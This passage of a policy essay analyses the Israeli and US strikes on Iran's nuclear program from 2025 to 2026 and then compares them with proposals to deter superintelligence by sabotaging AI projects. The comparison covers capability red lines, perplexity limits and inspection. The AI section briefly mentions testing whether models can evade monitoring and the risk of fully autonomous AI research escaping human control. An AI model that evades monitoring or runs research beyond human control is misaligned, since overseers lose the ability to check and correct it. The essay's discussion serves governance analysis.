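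The two cases suggest that a raid works best against a young program whose government has little ability or desire to start again, and Iran's program was advanced by 2025. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns that states with advanced programs may respond to a strike by intensifying them, and that a strike can drive the work underground and leave the attacker falsely confident.

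### The legal arguments

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense against an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how early that right begins. Some say a state must wait until the attack has started, and others say it may act against an imminent attack. A third group would also permit force against a more distant danger, especially one that threatens a state's survival. Like most international lawyers, the legal scholar Marko Milanovic considers this third position untenable. Middle East Eye quotes him calling Israel's attack "almost certainly illegal."

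Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, offers a more flexible test in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). A state may strike first if its enemy is committed to attacking and able to do so, and if waiting would deprive the state of its last chance to defend itself effectively. Schmitt developed the test after the attacks of September 2001, because terrorists or states with weapons of mass destruction might strike without warning.

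Schmitt found the test hard to apply to Iran. Iranian leaders had repeatedly called for Israel's destruction, but Iran had no nuclear weapon, so the test could be met only if it covered a weapon Iran might soon acquire. The round of talks scheduled for 15 June suggested that force was not yet the last resort, though Israel believed diplomacy had failed. Schmitt thought lawyers could reasonably argue either way, but that defending the attack would require reading every part of the test generously.

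Another defense of the attack does not depend on imminence. The Just Security article accepts that purely preventive self-defense is unlawful, but argues that Israel and Iran were already at war. Iran's allies had been attacking Israel since October 2023, and the two countries had exchanged direct strikes in 2024. On this view, the June attack escalated an existing war, and Israel would have to show that it was necessary and proportionate, not that a new Iranian attack was imminent. Milanovic objects that Israeli leaders described the attack's purpose as stopping a future nuclear threat. Schmitt agrees that the two countries were at war, but thinks an attack on nuclear sites after a relative lull needed its own justification.

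Dorothy Shea, the acting US representative at the UN, wrote in *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (United Nations, 2025) that the United States had acted in collective self-defense of Israel. She called Israel's attack the "latest stage" of an existing armed conflict and described the nuclear program as a threat, but did not claim that an Iranian attack was imminent. In a reply circulated by the United Nations (2025), Iran rejected what it called a false pretense of preemptive self-defense. According to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025), Iran also cited the Security Council's unanimous condemnation of the Osirak raid.

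The argument returned with the second war. McBrien (2026) reports in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC* that Washington again claimed to be defending both itself and Israel. The White House said that Iran had posed an "imminent" nuclear threat. According to the news site Zeale, Gabbard testified on 18 March 2026 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment program since the 2025 strikes, and that Trump alone was responsible for calling the threat imminent.

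## What sabotage and strikes destroyed, and what they left

The value of a preventive strike depends on how long it delays the target's program. The bombing of June 2025 was the largest attempt to delay Iran's nuclear program, but it followed at least fifteen years of sabotage and assassinations. We can compare its effects with theirs.

| Attempt | Main target | Damage | Estimated delay | What Iran did next |
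|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | Centrifuges at Natanz | About 1,000 machines | Up to two years, disputed | Replaced them and raised output |
| Killings, 2010–2012 | Scientists and engineers | Four dead | Unknown | Guarded its scientists more closely |
| Explosion, July 2020 | Centrifuge assembly workshop at Natanz | Much of the building | Months | Began a replacement inside a mountain |
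| Killing, November 2020 | Former head of the weapons project | One dead | Unknown | Enriched to 20%, cut inspectors' access |
| Explosion, April 2021 | Power supply at Natanz | Unknown number of centrifuges | Nine months, by an early guess | Enriched to 60% |
| Bombing, June 2025 | Enrichment and conversion plants, scientists | Nearly 22,000 centrifuges, at least 14 scientists | Six months or more | Shut out inspectors; no known enrichment |
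| War from February 2026 | Mainly leaders and armed forces | Few further nuclear losses | None, by a US estimate | Closed the Strait of Hormuz |

### Sabotage before 2025

Stuxnet was a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It interfered with the equipment controlling centrifuges at Natanz, making some spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never formally acknowledged it. Around the start of 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges.

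Officials in the Obama administration estimated that the Stuxnet worm delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. That is hard to reconcile with the output of the Natanz enrichment plant, which was higher in 2010 than in 2009. Output might have grown faster without the worm, but nobody can observe what would have happened, and every later estimate of delay has the same problem.

Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four scientists and engineers connected with the program. In November 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons project that Iran halted in 2003. Iran blamed Israel. How much the program lost with these men is unknown. In response to Fakhrizadeh's death, parliament passed a law within a week ordering enrichment to 20% and an end to inspectors' wider access, and the government had done both by the end of February 2021.

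After an explosion at Natanz in July 2020, Iran announced that it would rebuild its centrifuge workshop inside the nearby mountains, at a site outsiders call Pickaxe Mountain. Within a week of another explosion at Natanz in April 2021, it began enriching uranium to 60%. Iran also wanted leverage over the United States in those months, so the sabotage may have been more the occasion for these steps than the reason.

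One advantage of secret sabotage over bombing is that the victim can avoid retaliating without losing much face. But secrecy also makes sabotage a poor threat, because a government that denies an attack can hardly announce what would make the attacks stop. Iran, which never had terms to comply with, repaired the damage and built its next plant deeper underground.

### The twelve days of June 2025

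Israel sent about 200 aircraft in its first wave on 13 June. The wave's only nuclear target was Natanz, where Israel destroyed the above-ground pilot plant and the building that supplied the complex with electricity. Centrifuges spin so fast that a sudden loss of power can wreck them, so the attack may have ruined machines in the underground hall without a bomb reaching them. Later that day Israel bombed Isfahan, hitting the plant that turned uranium into gas, the unused line for making uranium metal, a fuel factory and a laboratory. Other aircraft attacked missile launchers and military commanders.

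On 19 June Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at Khondab, near Arak. Its original design might have given Iran plutonium for weapons, but engineers had changed the design under the 2015 deal, and the reactor was years from running. The Arms Control Association argues that Israel's decision to bomb the reactor and leave Fordow alone shows that it was not responding to an emergency. The point about Fordow is weak, because Israel had no bomb that could destroy it. The reactor is better evidence, because it posed no near-term danger and bombing it makes sense only as part of a campaign against the whole program.

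The United States attacked early on 22 June, Iranian time. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 massive ordnance penetrators, 12 of them on Fordow and two on Natanz, and a submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. Grossi told the IAEA's board the next day that the vibrations at Fordow had probably destroyed the centrifuges even if the bombs had not broken into the main hall.

Isfahan was the exception. CNN reported that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in a classified briefing that the storage tunnels there were too deep for even the largest American bomb. The missiles therefore seem to have been aimed at the tunnel entrances. Vice President JD Vance said the goal was to "bury" the uranium and keep Iran from enriching it further.

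Iran retaliated against the United States on 23 June by firing ballistic missiles at Al-Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Trump said Iran had given advance notice, which limited the damage. He announced a ceasefire within hours. Davenport interprets the warning as a sign that Iran wanted to prevent further escalation. The war had killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

### How far back the program went

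The argument about the damage began before anyone could inspect the sites. Within three days of Trump's claim to have obliterated them, MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) described the Defense Intelligence Agency's much lower estimate of the damage. By September, the Institute for Science and International Security had counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

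Later American estimates are more useful because analysts had more time and stated what they were measuring. Reuters reported some of them in May 2026, in a story the Miami Herald ran as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The New York Times published others that July, and The Jerusalem Post relayed them.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it measured | Reported by |
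|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June 2025 | Trump | "Obliterated" | Not specified | Arms Control Association |
| 24 June 2025 (published) | Defense Intelligence Agency | "Maybe a few months" | Setback to the program | Davenport |
| 25 June 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Ability to build nuclear weapons | Davenport |
| Late June 2025 | Gabbard | "Years" | Rebuilding Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan | Davenport |
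| 29 June 2025 | Grossi | "Matter of months" | Resuming some enrichment | Davenport |
| 2 July 2025 | Pentagon | One to two years | Setback to the program | Davenport |
| May 2026 (published) | US intelligence agencies | From 3–6 months to 9–12 months | Time to make a bomb, before and after the strikes | Miami Herald |
| July 2026 (published) | US intelligence agencies | Perhaps six months | Setback if Iran had started repairs at once | The Jerusalem Post |

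Several of these figures are compatible. Gabbard estimated how long Iran would need to rebuild three large plants, and Grossi estimated how soon it could run some centrifuges again. Both could be right, because a country does not need to rebuild Natanz to make one bomb. The Arms Control Association complained at the time that officials never explained what they were comparing the damaged program with.

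The estimate published in May 2026 is the most relevant to a threat against a weapon. Both ends of the range moved by six months, which is near the Defense Intelligence Agency's early figure, well short of the Pentagon's, and far from obliteration.

Wrecking nearly every known centrifuge gained so little because the parts of a nuclear program take very different amounts of time to replace. An underground enrichment hall takes years to dig and equip. Centrifuges take less time if the workshops and suppliers survive, and INSS (2025) judges that the war damaged Iran's capacity to make centrifuges but left its knowledge and experience intact. The stock of 60% enriched uranium, which seems to have survived, would take the longest to replace from scratch.

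A small plant with a single IR-6 cascade like those at Fordow would deliver about 870 separative work units a year. The time it would need to make enough uranium for one bomb would depend heavily on how enriched its feed already was.

| Starting material | Separative work for one bomb | Time for one cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 60% uranium | About 60 units | Under four weeks |
| 5% uranium | About 830 units | Eleven to twelve months |
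| Natural uranium | About 5,400 units | Six years |

The middle row assumes that the operators have plenty of 5% uranium and leave 2% in the waste. According to the IAEA, Iran had some 6,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 5% in June 2025, so it would have fallen back on this stock if it had lost everything above that level. Destroying the more highly enriched uranium would therefore have added most of a year to the work of a small secret plant. If Iran had one cascade's worth of centrifuges somewhere else, destroying those at Natanz would not have slowed that plant.

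Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the uranium hardly mattered because the strikes had destroyed the plant for turning it into metal, and Iran "can't do a nuclear weapon without a conversion facility." Iran does need such a facility, but it could be small. Iran had made small amounts of uranium metal in a laboratory at Isfahan, and the Arms Control Association thinks Iran could restore this ability fairly quickly.

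The loss of expertise is the hardest part to assess. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed." Documents preserve the physics of a bomb, but some of the practical judgment of people who have shaped explosives and cast metal is lost when they die. Some of the scientists Israel killed during the twelve days had worked on the old weapons project. Iran might now need longer to build a device, or might build one that fails, so the true delay could be longer than the American estimate. The effect of these losses would be visible only if Iran tried to build a bomb.

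### The surviving uranium

Nobody has verified that the uranium enriched to 60% survived. The main reason to think it did is that the strikes apparently did not target it. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican who supported the strikes, said after a briefing that the uranium "wasn't part of the targets." Representative Michael McCaul, also a Republican, understood that most of it was still there. In May 2026 Brewer told Reuters, "Iran still possesses all of its nuclear material, as far as we know."

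The IAEA believes that about half of the uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels, enough for five bombs by the agency's rule. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists Fordow, an older tunnel at Natanz and Pickaxe Mountain as other places where some may be buried. Some canisters at the bombed plants may have burst. Later evidence has undercut officials' early leaks that the centrifuges were largely intact, but in eighteen months no evidence has contradicted the same officials' claim that the uranium survived.

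Burying the uranium provided some warning time, since satellites would probably detect any digging, but that warning is useful only to a government prepared to bomb again.

### Whether the threat of more bombing stopped repairs

Three days after the ceasefire, a reporter asked Trump whether he would bomb Iran again if intelligence showed that it was enriching uranium to a worrying level, and he said he would, without question. This was a clearer deterrent threat than most earlier ones, and Iran could comply with it by leaving its ruined plants alone.

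By most accounts, Iran did not resume enrichment after the strikes. Western intelligence agencies found no sign of high-level enrichment or new nuclear facilities, according to Ynet's *Trump changes course on Iran as Israeli intelligence warns*. They did see activity at two unfinished sites, and digging meant to put equipment beyond the reach of American bombs. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* singled out Pickaxe Mountain as a place where Iran might one day make and assemble centrifuges and enrich uranium.

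American intelligence later judged that Iran could have recovered within about six months if it had started at once. If so, damage alone does not explain why Iran was still not enriching uranium eight months after the strikes. Its leaders chose to wait. Fear of another attack is a good explanation, since Israel had shown how closely it could watch them. But they were also negotiating again by early 2026, were short of money, and may have preferred to dig deeper before installing anything. Still, the pause is some of the best evidence in the record that a threat of disruption restrained Iran. It is better evidence than the conversion of uranium to oxide in 2013, because this time Iran stopped producing enriched uranium altogether.

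European governments were pressing Iran at the same time. Britain, France and Germany could restore the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 deal, but only until October 2025. In late August they started the thirty-day procedure for restoring them. They offered to postpone it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran's agreement with Grossi in September did not satisfy them, and the sanctions returned at the end of that month.

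The restored resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment. They also freeze assets and restrict trade in arms and missile technology. Russia and China, which buy most of Iran's exports, reject them as invalid. The sanctions had been most useful to the Europeans as a threat. Since 2023 they had threatened to impose them if Iran enriched uranium to weapons grade. Once they had imposed them for a different reason, they had little left to deter Iran from doing so.

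Iran's currency collapsed in December, and protests spread across the country. The security forces killed thousands of people. Trump, who had threatened to attack again, assembled the largest American force in the region since the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In February he said that Iran had restarted its nuclear program, a claim American intelligence did not support. But on 27 February Grossi reported regular and unexplained work at the bombed enrichment plants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked the next morning.

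The threat appears to have worked, but the attack came anyway. Anyone in Tehran who had argued for leaving the plants in ruins to avoid another war had lost the argument.

### The war of 2026

According to Fortune's *Iran regime change was unlikely in either short or long war* (2026), American leaders gave several reasons for the war, including setting back the nuclear program and preempting an Iranian missile attack. Trump said he would like to see the regime fall, but Hegseth denied that this was the aim. American intelligence had judged before the war that neither a short campaign nor a long one was likely to bring down the government.

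Vance justified the war by the need to keep Iran from a bomb, but it involved few nuclear targets. The attackers damaged the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz in the first days. They struck a centrifuge factory at Karaj again, wrecked a heavy water plant at Khondab, and hit a plant at Ardakan that processes uranium ore. Iran also reported attacks at Bushehr, where satellite images showed damage about 350 meters from the power reactor. JINSA said the campaign hit only sites already bombed in 2025, which is true of the enrichment plants but not of every target.

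Ore processing is the step furthest from a bomb, and a country that already has uranium enriched to 60% can go a long time without processing more ore. American officials considered sending ground troops into the Isfahan tunnels to seize the enriched uranium. That would have mattered far more than halting ore processing, but the raid would have been very dangerous.

In May 2026, after two months of war, American agencies still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, the same as the previous summer. Few important nuclear targets remained that aircraft could destroy, and the campaign had concentrated on other targets. Rubio argued that it had still made progress because Iran, having lost even more of its air defenses, would find it harder to protect its nuclear sites if it rushed to build a weapon. The weaker defenses would help anyone planning to bomb Iran again,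 but they would not lengthen the time it needed to build a bomb if no one attacked.

Iran retaliated far more broadly than it had the previous June, when it fired a single salvo after giving warning. Its attacks around the Gulf damaged commercial data centers, among other things, and its closure of the Strait of Hormuz left oil importers around the world facing shortages and inflation. This was closer to the unrestrained response that Eisenstadt had thought a cornered regime might make.

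### From the memorandum to December

Pakistan mediated the April ceasefire. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and the United States then blockaded Iran's ports. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum meant to maintain the ceasefire during sixty days of negotiations. According to Axios' *CIA director doubts Iran's intentions on deal, sources say* (2026), Iran repeated that it would never acquire a nuclear weapon and agreed to leave its program as it was while talks continued. The United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces. The two sides put off the two hardest questions, promising to "resolve the disposition of stockpiled enriched material" and to discuss future enrichment.

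This agreement was better designed than the ultimatums of 2025. Both sides could keep their promises by doing nothing, and each could see whether the other was complying, except with Iran's freeze on its nuclear work. The agreement broke down over the strait. On 7 July somebody struck three merchant ships off Oman. The United States blamed Iran and bombed it within hours, and each government accused the other of breaking the agreement, according to ABC7 Chicago's *CENTCOM launches 'powerful' airstrikes in response to Iranian attacks* (2026). The ceasefire was over the next day.

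The fighting since then has been intermittent. American forces struck rocket launchers at the end of August, their first attack in a month (ABC7 New York, 2026, *US forces strike Iranian rocket launchers on the Strait of Hormuz*). American aircraft hit a missile site on Qeshm Island on 17 November (Shahla and Judson, 2026, *U.S. Military Strikes Iranian Missile Site Near Strait of Hormuz*).

Diplomacy has been just as erratic. In the autumn Vance wrote to Rezaei proposing direct talks. According to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026), Trump told CNN on 8 November that renewed attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress. Four days later he took Vance off the Iran issue and announced that the United States did not need a deal.

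Sources disagree about whether the war is over. The Arms Control Association wrote in December that the June memorandum had "ended" it. But the memorandum only set a sixty-day deadline for ending the war, according to WTOP News' August report *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026). That deadline passed. In early December the United States was enforcing a blockade, Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, and ships were under attack there. On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the strait during an encounter with Iranian drones and missiles, apparently because another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake, according to PBS News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) counted six incidents involving tankers between that Friday and Sunday. The bombing of Iranian cities on the scale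 of March has stopped, but the conflict still looks like a war at lower intensity.

Araghchi said on 6 December that diplomacy was still possible but that there was no trust. "It was the Americans who bombed the negotiating table," he told a Qatari television station.

### Delay and its price

Judged alone, the June 2025 campaign set Iran's nuclear program back by at least six months with few losses for the attackers. The United States lost nobody, and Israel lost about 30 people. Iranian civilians suffered most of the immediate harm. The 2026 war was far more expensive and, by the American estimate, did not delay the program any further. The Pentagon put its spending at $48.3 billion by November, about half of what Kimball had estimated by the summer. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that the war also drained American weapons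 stocks. The Republicans lost Congress in November, and Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war." Trump said he would do it again because "long term, it's the only answer."

Whether to add the costs of the two wars together depends on whether the first led to the second. The dispute had other causes, including Iran's missiles and its killing of protesters. But the June strikes left the uranium in place and ended the inspections that might have shown what Iran was doing with it. American leaders also learned from the strikes that attacking Iran was safer than they had feared. At least some of this probably contributed to the second war in February.

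The 2015 deal kept breakout time at about a year, and building the bomb would have taken months more. After the bombing, American agencies estimated that the whole process would take nine months to a year. By that measure, Iran was closer to a bomb after losing nearly all its known centrifuges than it had been while running 5,060 of them under inspection. The comparison makes the deal look better than it was in one respect, because its main limits on centrifuges were due to lapse after ten years. Nobody could simply return to the deal in 2025, because Iran's engineers had learned too much since it was signed and Iran already had uranium enriched to 60%.

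Israel's supporters can fairly answer that the delay has lasted longer than estimated. Nearly eighteen months after the first strikes, Iran is not known to have enriched any uranium. That is three times the delay that the damage alone was expected to cause. But the delay depends partly on Iran's own caution, so it can end whenever its leaders change their minds.

### Whether Iran now wants a bomb more

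The most direct evidence concerns Mojtaba Khamenei, who American intelligence believes is much more interested in nuclear weapons than his father was, according to a New York Times report that Ynet summarized in July 2026. He has never called for them publicly. His father is said to have seen some use in a crude device too bulky for a missile, but Mojtaba would reportedly prefer a warhead small enough for a long-range missile, which would take Iran longer to build.

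The officials behind the report cautioned that most of the intelligence dates from before the war. Mojtaba was wounded in the strike that killed his father and had not appeared in public by late July. The evidence therefore suggests that the attackers killed a leader who had held back from a bomb for two decades and that a man with fewer doubts replaced him, not that being bombed changed Mojtaba's mind. Critics of the strikes had predicted a different mechanism, though the result could be the same.

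Rosemary Kelanic makes the more familiar argument in Defense Priorities' *Iran’s new leader is more open to pursuing a nuclear weapon* (2026). She thinks the war gave Iran a much greater incentive to build a weapon as a deterrent. That is plausible, but it is an inference about what Iran's leaders ought to want, and they have another deterrent in the strait that has already hurt their enemies. She also thinks a possible American offer to help Saudi Arabia enrich uranium made matters worse. That point may not hold, since a headline in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 7/28/26* (2026) quotes Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, as saying that the Saudi deal envisions no enrichment.

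Iran's actions are more ambiguous than either account suggests. It moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain after studying how deep the American bombs had gone at Fordow, and it sent troops there in case of a commando raid. According to *이란 새 최고지도자, 아버지보다 핵무기에 더 관심* (Kim, 2026), a Korean account of the Times report, American officials told the newspaper they had seen no move to restart the program, only steps to protect what was left. Iran would want to protect the centrifuges whether it had decided to build a bomb or only wanted to keep the option open. Mojtaba Khamenei approved the June memorandum, which included a promise never to acquire a nuclear weapon, but said that he disagreed with it "as a matter of principle."

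## How AI capability differs from uranium enrichment

Three months after the strikes of June 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compared the sabotage of AI projects with American policy toward Iran. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, where Adam Khoja also works. The paper described its proposal as "AI preemption, analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts." Like the attack on Iran, an attack on an AI project would be preventive rather than preemptive, since it would come before the rival had superintelligence, let alone used it.

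The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state with sole access to superintelligence might invent weapons that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not trust a promise of peaceful use, so they would try to stop the project before it finished. The rivals might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Expecting this, each state would have less reason to race to build superintelligence.

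They suggest drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion," in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. They think this fully autonomous AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one. It could also leave nobody in control of the result, which would alarm even the allies of the state responsible.

MAIM resembles the threats against Iran more than it resembles nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. The table compares AI and uranium enrichment on six points. A difference counts for MAIM if it makes threatened disruption more likely to work against an AI project than it was against Iran, and against MAIM if it makes success less likely.

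| Point | Iran's enrichment | Advanced AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of measure | Percentages and kilograms that inspectors could check | Several scores that can disagree | Against MAIM |
| Visible inputs | Centrifuges, some of them under a mountain | Very large data centers, mostly above ground | For MAIM while development stays concentrated |
| Warning time | Days to bomb material, then months to a weapon | Disputed, from days to years | Probably against |
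| Product | Uranium, which nobody can copy | Files, which a thief can copy | Mostly against |
| Civilian value and ownership | Modest value, state-owned | Very high value, mostly private | Mostly against |
| Power to retaliate | Missiles, militias and the Strait of Hormuz | Nuclear weapons | Makes threats harder to believe and promises easier |

### A unit of measure

Inspectors could report Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% to a tenth of a kilogram, but no instrument can measure as precisely how close a company is to fully autonomous research. In Altman and Miller's terms, the proposed line is not arbitrary, because research without people differs in kind from research with them, but it is imprecise and hard to verify. It may also be incomplete, since a company could keep a few people nominally in charge while AI systems did nearly all the work.

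Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect a state to approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack, much as Iran approached a bomb. David Abecassis makes a similar criticism in *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier AI development. Three of his seven conditions for successful deterrence concern the red line: a rival must be unable to reach the dangerous outcome without crossing it, the threatener must be able to monitor it, and both sides must understand where it lies. Abecassis doubts that a red line at autonomous AI research meets these conditions, because AI systems speed up research gradually and even their developers cannot reliably predict what the next model will do.

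A recent audit supports his view. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, with far better access than any foreign government could expect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

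In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that looks more like an enrichment percentage. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Researchers then show the model N tokens of new text and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. They calculate

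log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a better model would score lower. Researchers also call this score the pretraining loss.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The plan was for companies to restrain themselves, but a government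 that wanted to threaten sabotage at a set level of capability would need a similar measure.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Faisal (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan's best evidence came from OpenAI's models. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

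| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

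Uranium held at 60% enrichment does not move closer to 90% when its owner improves something else, but AI models can become more capable while their perplexity stays the same. Ivanov estimated the size of this effect for open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the pattern held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, especially once a cap forced companies to rely on other methods.

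Companies also measure perplexity in different units. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum in the formula is 130 for both. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their scores are 1.0 and 0.65. Developers could solve this by dividing by the number of characters instead and agreeing on a common text, but the problem with reinforcement learning would remain.

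Kaplan would combine a score for finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies. This would cover more of what matters, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study published in November, reports that tests of finished models are becoming harder to build. METR had to add tasks that would take people far longer than its earlier ones, and open-ended tasks with no automatic check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. So models seem to lag in some of the judgment that autonomous research would require, but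 it takes expert graders to detect this.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Courts likewise enforce vague words such as "reasonable." Governments could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through talks. If talks failed, a government could use a limited act of sabotage to show its rival that it had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be too vague.

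Vague threats can deter, but Iran kept advancing its nuclear program when American officials said only that it must not come "too close for comfort." Sabotage also seems to be an unreliable way to show a country where a red line is, since Iran began enriching uranium to a higher level after the 2021 explosion at Natanz.

Inspection would help, and MAIM's supporters want governments to obtain it by threatening sabotage. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one. Inspectors had access in Iran because the country accepted safeguards when it joined the Nonproliferation Treaty, decades before anyone threatened its enrichment plants. No comparable treaty gives inspectors access to AI companies.

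### Buildings, chips and power

Large AI projects are easier to find and hit than Fordow was. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so big and hot that a state could not easily put them underground. Powerful states could also interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against these threats, but doing so would slow it down in the AI race.

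For now this difference favors MAIM, because several states could damage an ordinary building full of computers, whereas only the United States had a bomb that could threaten Fordow. The advantage may not last, since Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers might spread training across many sites or build hidden ones. A threat of attack would give them a reason to do so. Iran responded in a similar way when it moved work into a mountain after sabotage at Natanz. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification as evidence of hostile intent, but a state that only feared sabotage would fortify too.

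Seeing a data center is also less informative than seeing a centrifuge plant. Physics fixes the separative work needed to produce a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, so an analyst who knows a plant's capacity and feed can calculate its maximum output. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability isn't fixed in this way, and it keeps falling as methods improve. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. Outside estimates had been far higher.

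Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, identified a related weakness in planned AI laws in the United States, Europe, Britain and China. The laws largely assumed that better AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that use more computation to reason when they answer a question. The research group Epoch AI likewise argues that some training methods yield more capability than others for the same amount of computing.

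The same chips can serve chatbot users one day and train a new model the next. Iran's centrifuges could also switch purposes, but they left traces that inspectors could find. A satellite image of a data center does not show what the chips are computing.

Abecassis therefore wants governments to draw their lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Like Netanyahu in 2012, he prefers a line where violations would be visible, and outsiders could monitor these activities far more easily than autonomous research. But an earlier line would prohibit or restrict a great deal of harmless work and require the target to give up more. Threats against Iran worked worst when they demanded a large sacrifice. A line at chip manufacture would also come too late to prevent a build-up that has already happened, much like Witkoff's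 line against enrichment.

### Time between warning and danger

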